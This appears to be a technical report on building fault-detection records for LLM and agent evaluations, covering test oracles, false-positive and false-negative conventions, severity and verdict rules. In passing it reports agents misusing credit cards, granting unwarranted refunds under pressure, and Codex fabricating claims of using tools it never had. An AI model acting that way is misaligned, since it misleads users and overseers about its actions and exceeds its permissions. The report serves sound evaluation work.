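# Designing fault-detection records for LLM evaluations: pass/fail oracles, severity criteria, false positives and false negatives

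## What a fault-detection record is, and the terms it uses

A fault-detection record documents one specific way in which a system built on a large language model can go wrong. It describes the fault, the test that looks for it, the rule for judging each output, the criteria for how bad a failure is, and how often the check gives the wrong verdict. A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. When developers connect a model to databases, payment systems or web browsers so that it can act as well as write, the result is called an agent. An evaluation gives a model or an agent prepared tasks and grades what it does.

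Most evaluations end in a benchmark score, usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that the system completed. This score is a reasonable way to rank systems, but it doesn't answer narrow questions well. Suppose, as a running example, that a company wants to know whether its customer-service agent ever tells a customer that it has issued a refund when the payment ledger shows none. The company cannot learn from the score whether anyone looked for this fault, whether the evaluation could have detected it, or whether the grader would have judged it correctly.

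### What a score leaves out

Many agent benchmarks check only the end result, so they can miss faults that occur along the way. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. When they searched the logs with the help of a language model, they found previously unreported behaviour, including agents that misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

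*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly the same score. But on tasks where the customer pushed for an exception to company policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an unwarranted credit, refund or upgrade. A buyer who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect this difference. The factor of four is rough because the comparison rests on 13 tasks and on a language model's reading of the logs.

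Whether an evaluation can detect a fault depends on its instrumentation and its observation point. Instrumentation is everything that captures, stores and passes on evidence of what the system did. The observation point is the place in the system where the evaluation captures behaviour, for example before or after a filter that blocks some outputs. The refund agent's true and false announcements can use exactly the same words, so an evaluation that stores the conversation but not the ledger cannot tell them apart. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, add that a weak detection score alone does not show whether the evidence was too thin or the detection method too poor.

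The verdict can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 τ-Bench Airline tasks: nine had inconsistencies with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average share that agents completed reliably over five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it; in 4.7%, the task was broken. One benchmark had no wrong verdicts among 24, while another had five among 23.

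Errors can occur even when an evaluation's builders care about rigor. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose builders had called for more rigorous agent evaluation. The maintainers reproduced all three from their own archive and added disclosures within five weeks.

A fault-detection record covers these matters for one fault. For the refund agent, it would state the requirement (the agent announces a refund only if the ledger contains it), the conversations used to test the agent, the observation points for the message and the ledger, and the rule for deciding pass or fail from this evidence. It would record severity, which is how bad the consequence of a failure is, separately from how often failures happen. Kirgis and colleagues explain that this is needed because a coding agent that makes a small syntax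 error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project both count as one failed task. The record would also set a tolerance before the run, which is the failure rate, or the departure from a baseline, that the team will accept.

The closest existing documents are flaw reports, which researchers and users submit after they encounter a problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for collecting these reports and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Most of the systems had no standard field for details such as the model's version or the product through which the reporter used it. Unlike a flaw report, a fault-detection record begins before the run, so it can also document a search that found nothing.

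### Fault, failure and cause

In this report, a fault is a defined, repeatable way in which the model or the system around it breaks a stated requirement. A failure is one observed output or action in which the fault appears. If the refund agent announces a nonexistent refund on Monday and another on Thursday, that is one fault and two failures. A repeatable fault need not produce a failure every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may fail once and then succeed several times.

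The cause is a separate matter. The customer reads the same false statement whether the model made the refund up, the payment software timed out and returned an ambiguous message, or somebody left the sentence in a template. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) likewise treats two faults as equivalent for testing purposes if they shift the measured behaviour in the same way, whatever the mechanism. It is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

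Following Gaikwad here is practical because an evaluator who defines the fault by its cause will miss the same false message when it has a different cause, and the cause is often unknown at the time of testing. The drawback is that engineers can't tell from the record alone what to repair. To handle this, Dong and colleagues first decide whether a failure is genuine and only then diagnose where the agent went wrong, so benchmark defects are never counted as the agent's mistakes.

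Engineers from other fields may use "fault" differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the presumed cause of an error, an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the service departs from correct service. Such a fault can lie dormant for years. Under these definitions, the timed-out payment software would be the fault, but here it is called the cause. *Some Key Terms for Network Fault and Problem Management* (Davis, Farrel and colleagues, 2026) uses "fault" for an undesired event at a particular moment, which is closer to what is called a failure here.

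### The oracle and the oracle problem

In software testing, the oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output passes or fails. It can be a string comparison, a database query, a person, or a second language model. An LLM judge is a language model used as the oracle; it is given instructions and the output to grade.

For many outputs there is no easy way to know what is right, which is called the oracle problem. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. Soon afterwards, Elaine Weyuker wrote about programs whose correct answers are not readily available, but noted that a tester can often still recognise a wrong one. DevelopSense, a site on software testing, gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine, which cannot exceed 1. The 2015 survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, drew on 694 publications and concluded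 that a human must make the final judgement when specifications and other automatic aids are not enough.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a systematic review, describes how a language model can now write the oracle for a program or act as the oracle itself. Verdicts that used to need a person now take little effort to produce, though their accuracy still has to be established. The refund agent shows how the problem can affect only one half of a test. A query to the ledger can determine whether a refund exists, but not whether "you should see the money shortly" amounts to a claim that the agent has issued one.

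Barr and colleagues formally define the two ways an oracle can be wrong. They posit a ground-truth oracle *G* that always gives the right answer, though they acknowledge that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. A practical oracle *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct, *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*. In general, an oracle cannot be both. Because *G* is usually unknown, evaluators measure the oracle's error rates against a calibration set of outputs with trusted labels.

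### The four outcomes of a check

Suppose an oracle grades 500 outputs, 50 of which are real failures. These counts are invented and unrelated to the refund agent.

| | Real failure | Acceptable output |
|---|---|---|
| **Oracle flags it** | True positive: 30 | False positive: 45 |
| **Oracle passes it** | False negative: 20 | True negative: 405 |

A false positive is acceptable behaviour that the oracle flags as a fault. A false negative is a real failure that the evaluation does not flag. Three rates follow from the table:

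- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the oracle flags: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that the oracle passes: 405 of 450, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures: 30 of 75, or 40%.

The oracle flags 15% of the outputs as failures although only 10% are, so the reported failure rate is too high. It also misses two in every five actual failures. A high rate of one kind of error, such as false positives, does not show that an oracle makes few errors of the other kind.

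Precision also depends on how common the fault is. If *p* is the share of outputs that are real failures, then

precision = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

With *p* at 10%, this gives the 40% above. If *p* is 1%, the same oracle's precision drops to about 6%, and anyone reviewing the flagged outputs will spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

Some cases fit none of the four cells. Barr and colleagues allow an oracle to return no verdict for some behaviour, and Dong and colleagues could not settle five of their 150 runs from the released evidence. An evaluator who records such cases as passes counts missing evidence as good results. A failure that the instrumentation never captured does not reach the oracle, but it is still a false negative of the evaluation.

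### Which result counts as "positive"

In this report, "positive" means "flagged as a fault", just as a positive medical test means the test found signs of the disease. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) glossary follows the same convention and defines a false-negative result as one that misses a real defect.

Papers on the accuracy of answers often use the opposite convention. They study verifiers, programs that accept or reject a model's answer, and they call a correct answer the positive case, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example from a set of 500 mathematics problems. The reference answer to one problem was the fraction 448/15625, the model gave the equal decimal 0.028672, and an exact-match rule rejected it. The paper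 counts this as a false negative, but in the convention used here it is a false positive because the oracle flagged acceptable work.

Confusing the two uses of "false positive" can reverse a finding. On those 500 problems, an LLM judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, and the paper reports the 168 as false positives. In a fault-detection record a false positive is a false alarm, so a reader who kept the paper's term would think the judge's main weakness was rejecting correct answers, when it more often accepted wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this literature, cites the result as evidence that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers, with exceptions including one that wrongly rejected 39.2% of correct responses. The 168 are 33.6% of all 500 answers, not of the wrong ones, so that percentage alone is not enough to calculate the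 judge's sensitivity.

The rates derived from these terms swap too. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, which this report calls specificity. *VerifierBench* (2026) gives a verifier that rejects everything a true-positive rate of 0% and a true-negative rate of 100%; under this report's definitions, the same verifier has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Dong and colleagues use "evaluator false negative" for correct work that the checker rejected, which is a false positive in this report. *VerifierBench* also uses a clearer term, "false rejection", and it helps to describe the event in that way before copying a figure from one literature into another.

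### Testing the model and testing the check

An evaluation result depends on both the model and the check on the model, and either can be at fault. When the check is what is being tested, Gaikwad calls it the "detector under test". The detector includes the judges, classifiers, sampling rules and thresholds that determine whether a change for the worse raises a signal. The language model is part of the test environment, which means the tester holds it constant. Gaikwad wrote the draft for systems that monitor live services. It contains only definitions, and the companion document on methods has not been written. The distinction between detector and model also applies, with little adjustment, to evaluations before release.

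Ordinary use gives little information about how well a detector works. Gaikwad observes that undetected faults leave no trace in production records, so an operator cannot compute from those records what share of faults the detector catches. Audits of past verdicts can be limited in a similar way. Dong and colleagues sampled only runs marked as failures, so they could estimate how often the benchmarks rejected good work but not how often the benchmarks passed bad work. A tester can get around this problem with a planted fault, which is a known fault inserted deliberately to see whether the evaluation finds it.

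Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a test defect that was mistaken for a property of the model. Ballı was measuring how well LLM judges tell faithful answers from false ones. One judge chose correctly about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English, and the gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. A follow-up experiment seemed to confirm it. The gap was actually caused by a length limit that Ballı had set for the judges' one-letter verdicts, which also cut one model's false Turkish answers down to a few words. The gap disappeared after Ballı corrected the limit. The statistical checks had all measured the judges' behaviour, so the fault was found only by reading the raw test items by hand.

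A month-to-month rise in the refund agent's flagged conversations might be due to a worse model, a new version of the LLM judge, or a different observation point. Gaikwad's draft therefore treats the judge's version as part of the detector's configuration and forbids comparing results from different observation points. A fault-detection record likewise needs to include the version and settings of both the check and the model.

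## Writing the specification: what each field must state

No standard lays down the contents of a fault-detection record. Twelve fields are enough for a reader to repeat the test and judge its result, and an evaluator can fill them in this order:

1. the requirement that the fault breaks, and its source
2. the fault statement
3. the conditions that trigger the fault
4. the system under test
5. the inputs and the number of runs
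6. the evidence captured and the observation point
7. the oracle and its version
8. the tolerance
9. the severity criteria
10. the known error rates of the oracle
11. the verdict rule
12. the owner and the date

*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) divides a test case into similar parts: the system, the goal, the oracles and the inputs. It puts the system first because many tests can share it. A fault-detection record starts instead with the requirement, which usually stays the same when a company replaces the model.

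### The requirement and the fault statement

The requirement field contains the rule that the fault breaks and its source, such as a company policy, a contract or a law. Without this information, a reader may mistake the evaluator's preference for an obligation and conclude that a system is faulty when it behaved as its owner intended.

A vague source causes similar trouble. FLARE-AI, a reporting system built by Longpre and colleagues, includes a sample report about an attack that recovered part of a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The report cites only an "implicit expectation" that weights stay private and a possible breach of the terms of service. The recipient would still have to find out whether the terms forbid the attack.

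The fault statement has to be precise enough that a second person can apply it to the same outputs and get the same result. Suppose the company with the invented refund agent begins with this:

> The agent hallucinates refunds.

"Hallucination" is the usual word for false content that a model presents as fact, so the sentence points to a cause inside the model. One grader would therefore leave out cases in which the payment software timed out, and another would count them. It is also unclear whether a promise to refund the customer tomorrow counts, or what the grader should compare the message with. If two people graded the conversations in different months, the company could mistake their disagreement for a change in the agent. A better version is:

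> The agent tells a customer that the company has refunded an order, and the payment ledger contains no refund for that order when the message reaches the customer.

This version covers the false message whatever its cause. The words "has issued" exclude promises. The last clause specifies when to make the comparison, because a refund entered the next day would otherwise make a false message look true.

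The company can attach examples to settle wording that is still borderline. "I've refunded your order" counts. So does "you should see the money shortly", because a customer will take it to mean the refund has gone through. "I've asked the billing team to refund you" does not count. A refund of the wrong amount is a different fault and needs its own record.

### Trigger conditions, system and runs

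The next field lists the conditions under which the fault appears or the evaluator expects it to appear. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied 255 bug reports from four agent projects. All of the bugs depended on how the harness handled a particular response from the model. The harness is the code that passes messages to the model and carries out its tool calls.

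In one of these reports, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had edited several files in a Java project. The harness then compressed the long conversation into a summary that left out the edits, and the agent started planning as if it had done nothing. An evaluator who tested only short tasks would miss this fault and could conclude that the agent keeps track of its work.

For the refund agent, the conditions might be that the refund request fails or times out and that the customer presses for confirmation, both of which a tester can create. Guesses about causes inside the model are less useful. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that a reporter could know whether training data or hidden instructions had caused a flaw, especially in a closed system, and suggested making such questions optional.

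The entry for the system under test covers the model and its version, the prompt, the tools, the settings and the access route, meaning the product or interface the tester used to reach the model. It should also cover the harness, because a reader who knew only the model's name would blame the model for behaviour that the surrounding code had shaped. Chen and colleagues looked at cases in which a model called a real tool but supplied an unexpected value. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, 11 of 12 such cases ended in a crash. In Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line agent, the most common outcome was a loop of repeated attempts, which occurred in 13 of 29 cases.

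The access route matters because the same model can be offered in many places. Developers gave Longpre and colleagues the example of Claude, which comes in several versions and modes and is available on a website, through an API and inside other companies' products. FLARE-AI's sample report is unclear on this point. It lists ChatGPT, the API and a test environment together as one system. It gives the version as GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description mentions a final layer of weights taken from each of two other models, ada and babbage.

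Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, collected more than 200,000 evaluation results in a shared format, but for about 99% of the runs they could not tell which service had supplied the model. They also cite LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because evaluators used different testing software. Anyone who compared the scores without knowing this would have mistaken the gap for a large difference in ability.

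Settings are missing almost as often. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%. This omission matters because an output limit caused the spurious gap between Turkish and English that Ballı traced.

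A record needs the run's settings as well as its identifier. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the Every Eval Ever format, one reviewer asked whether two runs of the same model with different settings would share an identifier. Another replied that each run gets its own, but the recommended identifier consists of the evaluation's name, the model and a time, so it doesn't show the settings.

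The inputs field contains the test conversations, or a recipe for generating them, along with the number of different inputs and how many times each one ran. A reader who sees only a total of 200 outputs can't tell whether they came from 200 inputs run once each or one input run 200 times, and may assume broad coverage where there was only repetition. Repetition is still useful because, as Dobslaw and colleagues point out, a model can answer the same prompt differently even with its temperature set to zero.

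They also suggest listing variations of the input, both rewordings that keep the meaning and changes that alter it. For the refund agent, "where's my refund?" and "have you sent my money back?" test the same situation, while a request from a customer whose order does not qualify tests a different one.

### The evidence and the oracle

The evidence field lists what the evaluation stores, such as messages, tool calls and database entries, and the observation point for each. In another report from the study by Chen and colleagues, Codex said it had started a program, opened a browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to these tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. Of the study's 20 cases of fabricated statements, 18 produced no crash, warning or other visible sign of trouble. An evaluator who stored only the agent's final reply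 could easily have passed these cases.

With this field, the descriptive part of the refund agent's record is ready. All of its contents are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement and source | The agent announces a refund only if the payment ledger contains it. Source: the company's refund policy. |
| Fault statement | The agent tells a customer that the company has issued a refund for an order, and the payment ledger contains no refund for that order when the message reaches the customer. |
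| Trigger conditions | The refund request fails, times out or returns an unclear answer; the customer asks for confirmation. |
| System under test | The customer-service agent as customers use it, including its model, prompt, tools, settings and harness. |
| Evidence and observation point | The message as the customer receives it, after any filter; the refund tool's calls and replies; the ledger entries for the order at that moment. |

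The company would still have to add exact versions, and the completed record will need numbers for the runs, the tolerance and the oracle's errors.

The oracle field identifies what gives the verdict, precisely enough for someone else to rerun it. For a database query, this means the query itself. For an LLM judge, it means the judge's model version, instructions and settings, and the code that turns its answer into a pass or a fail. If the record leaves out the judge's version, a lower pass rate caused by a stricter judge will look like the result of a worse agent.

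### Tolerance, severity and the verdict

The specification needs to state the tolerance and the date it was chosen, which has to be before the run. A team that chooses its tolerance after seeing the results can call almost any failure rate acceptable, and later readers will believe that the system met a standard set in advance.

Public reporting rarely includes commitments of this kind. Reuel and colleagues' format omits most decisions that evaluators make before a run, because published documents seldom mention them. The format does have a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan filed before the test, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks they examined.

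The severity field should describe the consequences that qualify for each rating. FLARE-AI's sample report rates the theft of model weights "high" for severity and "uncommon" for prevalence. It is right to rate them separately, but another grader will learn little from "high" without a description of what qualifies. If the criteria are missing, a manager may assume that two teams' "high" ratings are equally urgent, or that the most frequent fault is the worst.

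Longpre and colleagues consulted researchers, some of whom noted that flattery or subtle misinformation can seem minor for one user and still be severe across a population. FLARE-AI now asks for separate ratings of the harm to individuals and to society.

Next, the evaluator should record the oracle's sensitivity and specificity, and the calibration set used to measure them. If nobody has measured them, the entry should be "not measured", because readers who see a blank may treat the share of flagged outputs as the true failure rate.

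Every Eval Ever can record standard errors and confidence intervals, but these normally describe how much a score might change with a different sample. If a judge consistently misses one kind of failure, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the error in the score.

The verdict rule turns the oracle's verdicts on individual runs into one result for the whole test. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines several. A test of data format might fail on one violation in many runs, while a test of politeness might pass if most responses are polite. Without a written rule, two teams can report opposite results from the same verdicts. Dobslaw and colleagues examined three popular open-source testing tools, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, and found that none could combine repeated runs of the same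 input, so an evaluator using one would have to do that separately.

The rule also has to cover runs that produced no verdict. Batzner and colleagues describe a program that converts logs from the testing tool lm-eval-harness into the Every Eval Ever format. When a sample has no numeric score, the program enters a score of zero and marks the answer incorrect. This may be harmless in a benchmark with few missing scores, but in a fault-detection record it would count missing evidence as failures and make the system look worse than the evidence supports.

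### The owner and the date

The owner is the person or team that answers questions about the record and decides what happens after a failure. Without a named owner, people may assume somebody is already fixing the problem. Chen and colleagues found that in 116 of their 255 bug reports, developers joined the discussion without making clear where the fix should go. In another 38, no developer took part.

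A developer who responds to a report may still disagree with the person who filed it. One user complained that Codex had overwritten changes to a file and proposed that the harness check the file's version first. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem needed a fix in the model. To help with such disputes, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) recommends that developers name the team responsible for answering challenges and publish its review criteria and deadlines.

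The record needs both the date of the run and the date the record was last revised. Every Eval Ever requires only the entry's creation date, so a valid entry can make an old result look recent. The project's proposed correction procedure is worth copying. Maintainers would keep the original entry, add a corrected one, and link the two so that anyone who had relied on the original could see what changed.

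### What the existing formats cover

The four formats mentioned so far serve different purposes. FLARE-AI describes a problem somebody has already found. Every Eval Ever stores the results of one evaluation run, with an optional second file for individual outputs. Evaluation Cards combines those results with information about benchmarks and models, and shows what is missing. EvalCards, despite the similar name, is a separate proposal for a short summary of one model's evaluations.

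| Field | FLARE-AI | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and source | Possible policy violation | No | Goal of the benchmark only | No |
| Fault statement | Free-text description | No | No | No |
| Trigger conditions | Steps to reproduce | Only through stored prompts | No | No |
| System under test | Product, model and version | Model; platform, settings and tools optional | As Every Eval Ever, with some gaps flagged | Model and prompting method |
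| Inputs and runs | Steps to reproduce; optional statistics | Prompts and sample counts, optional | Dataset and its size | Benchmark name |
| Evidence and observation point | Evidence files; no observation point | Messages and tool calls, optional; no observation point | Reference to stored outputs | No |
| Oracle and version | No | Metric; judge and its prompt, optional | As Every Eval Ever | Metric name |
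| Tolerance | No | No | Link to a preregistration | No |
| Severity criteria | Rating only | No | Risk categories for the benchmark | Link to outside risk assessments |
| Oracle's error rates | No | No | No | No |
| Verdict rule | No | Only whether a lower score is better | No | No |
| Owner and date | Reporter and date | Source organisation; run date optional | As Every Eval Ever | Team that answers challenges |

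None of the four has a dedicated field for the oracle's error rates or for a complete verdict rule, and the closest any of them comes to stating a tolerance is a link to a plan. Reuel and colleagues omit these partly on purpose, because they want to show readers the gaps in a report without assigning grades or pass/fail thresholds.

A smaller project shows that at least one of these gaps is easy to fill. Drupal's *The portable JSON Schemas* documents the file formats of an evaluation add-on for Drupal, a system for building websites. The add-on's format for a reusable LLM judge covers calibration as well as the judge's prompt and score type.

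It is simpler to keep the fault-detection record as a separate document, listing the identifiers of the runs it relies on, than to add the missing fields to an Every Eval Ever entry. A team could put them in the entry's free-form "additional details" section, but other people's software would not check for them there.

### Completeness and the burden on the writer

Adding fields to a form does not always add much information. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, used 53 fields to cover 19 categories of information. A framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covered 21 categories with 29 fields, and one of OpenAI's forms covered 11 with seven.

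Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who submit reports wanted short forms, but recipients wanted more detail. As a compromise, the FLARE-AI form has six required fields (an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the date) and up to 30 in all. Some questions appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant, and reporters can answer "unknown". Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found themselves. The team has not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or helps companies deal with them faster.

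The evidence is better on what happens to optional fields. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete entries so that they can include older results, which is sensible for an archive but leaves many blanks. Reuel and colleagues checked each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields and found a median completeness of 10.7%. They also examined 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers had reported none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and the outside evaluators had reported 16.6% of them on average.

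Generating descriptions automatically seems to improve completeness more than relying on people to fill in fields voluntarily. Among the benchmarks with reported results for GPT-5, those with an automatically generated description were 93% complete, and the rest were 11% complete. Completeness here means only that a field has content, so these percentages do not show that the generated text is accurate or thorough.

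Dhar and colleagues want their cards to be easy to write, but their examples show that such cards can leave out important information. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has "N.A." as the metric for six of its 11 capability benchmarks and in every cell of the safety section. A reader cannot tell whether nobody tested the model's safety or nobody published the results.

A fault-detection record is easier to complete because its author usually runs the test. Software can copy the model version, settings, dates and tool calls from the logs, while a person writes the requirement, the fault statement and the severity criteria. Requiring an entry in all twelve fields is therefore reasonable, as long as the form has separate answers for "unknown", "not measured" and "not applicable". The fault statement, the tolerance and the verdict rule need real entries before the run, since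 anyone who writes them afterwards may already know the results.

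## Choosing the oracle that decides pass or fail

An evaluator choosing an oracle has to decide why its verdict should be believed and how it will reach that verdict. *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, the systematic review from July 2026, calls these the source of authority and the mechanism. Its running example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year and returns "false" for 1900. A tester might accept this result because it follows from the calendar rules, because a second program gives the same answer, because last year's version did, or because a language model judges it correct. The same line of test code could express any of these reasons, so a reader can't tell from the code how far to trust the verdict.

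The term "LLM judge" describes a mechanism but not the basis for its verdicts. Among the 22 reviewed studies that used one, the judge relied on the model's own knowledge in nine, a specification in eight, people's criteria in three, and existing code or an earlier version in two. A record should therefore name both the mechanism and the basis, for example "an LLM judge applying the company's refund policy".

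### Where the authority comes from

The review lists seven sources of authority: a specification, existing code or tests, a separate implementation, an earlier version, criteria that people supply, a model's own knowledge, and general signs of trouble such as a crash. It first included 54 studies from a search of three databases, of which 28 (52%) rested mainly on a specification. Adding studies found by following citations raised the total to 83 and lowered the share resting on a specification to 42% (35 studies).

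In the larger set, 38 studies reported weak or missing assertions, which cause false negatives by letting faults through, and 11 reported over-strict checks, which cause false positives by rejecting correct behaviour. The figures for the original 54 studies were 24 and 4. These counts suggest that missed faults are the bigger worry, although how often researchers report a problem may not match how often it happens. The counts also exclude studies that test language models themselves, so they describe only models that help to test other software.

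*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the source of authority matters. It tested customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Its software collected business rules from the agents' tool definitions, from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent) and from a language model's general knowledge of each business. Two authors then checked the rules and found that all of the rules from tool definitions were correct, compared with 91.2% of those from the prompts and 80.6% of those from the model's knowledge.

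Unwritten rules are harder to deal with. In one example, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent does it and charges Bob's card. Neither the prompt nor the tool definitions say that the person asking must own the reservation. Quan and colleagues count such cases as faults of the system as a whole because the business would not accept the behaviour, though one could argue that an agent can't break a rule it never received. Unwritten rules made up 45 of the 89 broken rules they found with one underlying model and 44 of 121 with another. An evaluator who takes the same view should ask the company to confirm the rule in writing, because otherwise the rule is only the evaluator's guess.

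An oracle based on existing code is convenient to build, but it accepts the code's bugs as correct behavior. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, asked five language models to write oracles from plain-language requirements, without showing them the code. Four of the models wrote oracles that agreed more closely with the requirement than with the software. The best model's oracles agreed with the requirement 88.9% of the time and with the software 85.9% of the time. This was a pilot with ten bugs from one Java library, so the gap is only suggestive.

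### Rules, recorded state and reference answers

Exact and rule-based checks apply a fixed test to text or logged events, so the same output always gets the same verdict. A check might compare two strings, look for a pattern, or confirm that one tool call came before another. Dobslaw and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts software issue reports into four categories. Code can confirm that the reply is exactly one of the four labels and that the number the program gives for a duplicate report came from its search tool, but it can't confirm that a report labeled "bug" describes a bug.

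The typical error is to match form when the requirement is about meaning. In the earlier example, an exact-match rule rejected a decimal answer because the reference was a fraction. For the refund agent, a search for the word "refunded" would flag "I haven't refunded your order yet" and pass "you should see the money shortly".

A rule can also be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. Quan and colleagues ran MANTRA, a test suite with fixed checks on the sequence of tool calls, and confirmed only 16 of the 281 violations it reported. The suite's instructions told the agents to act without asking for confirmation, so the reviewers did not count a missing confirmation as a fault, which may explain part of the gap.

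A state check examines what the agent changed in a database, file system or ledger. The τ-bench benchmarks compare the final database with the one a reference series of actions would have produced. Chen (2026) points out in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that this comparison does not depend on the language of the conversation, whereas the benchmarks' second check, which searches the agent's replies for required strings, does.

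State checks suit requirements about state, but they miss faults that don't show up in the final state. In the study by Quan and colleagues, about 60% of the runs with a fault could not be detected from the final state alone. In roughly 40% of faulty runs, the database had not changed. In the other undetectable runs, the agent left a state that a correct run could also have produced. For example, if the agent adds a bag to Bob's reservation, the final state is the same whether Bob or Alice asked for it.

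A state check can also read the wrong state. Chen found that τ-bench's scoring function loads the reference solution into the database to compute the expected result, and doesn't restore the agent's final state afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again. But Chen's testing software read it after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself and reported a success rate of 94.3% instead of the correct 65.5%. Chen calls this an integration failure because neither piece of software would have produced the wrong score alone.

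*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, states that the evidence an oracle receives must come from the execution being assessed. For the refund agent, that means the ledger as it stood when the message arrived.

A reference answer is a stored example of a correct response to one input. It works well when there is only one right answer, such as an account balance, but most conversations have many. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for agents as a distribution, because the same query can produce different but equally acceptable replies. If the company stored "I'm sorry, the refund did not go through" as the correct reply, a strict comparison would reject an agent that honestly said the payment system was down.

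The answer key can be wrong too, especially if a language model wrote it. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had two small open models write test inputs and expected outputs for programming problems. On one set of 114 problems, when three accepted programs all gave the same output for an input, the models' expected outputs matched it only 27.8% and 50.1% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but their answer keys would still be based only on the model's own knowledge.

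### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a correct answer by checking how the outputs for related inputs compare. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication between a relation on the inputs and a relation on the outputs:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

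Here *f* is the model. If the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ and the outputs break *R*ₒ, the test reports a fault. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral", then "entailment" after the researchers paraphrased the input. At least one answer had to be wrong, and the researchers did not need to know which.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. They examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults.

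Most false positives came from changes to the input that went too far or not far enough. One relation requires the same answer after a spelling mistake, but the software turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Others came from comparing outputs. David Bowie could be called the "singer" or the "author" of "Space Oddity", and a similarity score may treat these answers as contradictory. The problem doesn't arise in mathematics, because *x*² = (−*x*)² holds exactly. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the method, concludes that the ambiguity of language makes false positives hard to avoid.

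False negatives are a larger limitation. In about 27% of the tests, the model answered the original input incorrectly but the relation still held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore flagged only about 27% of the wrong answers (10 of every 37). They also caught some faults that the answer key missed, because the key didn't cover the altered input.

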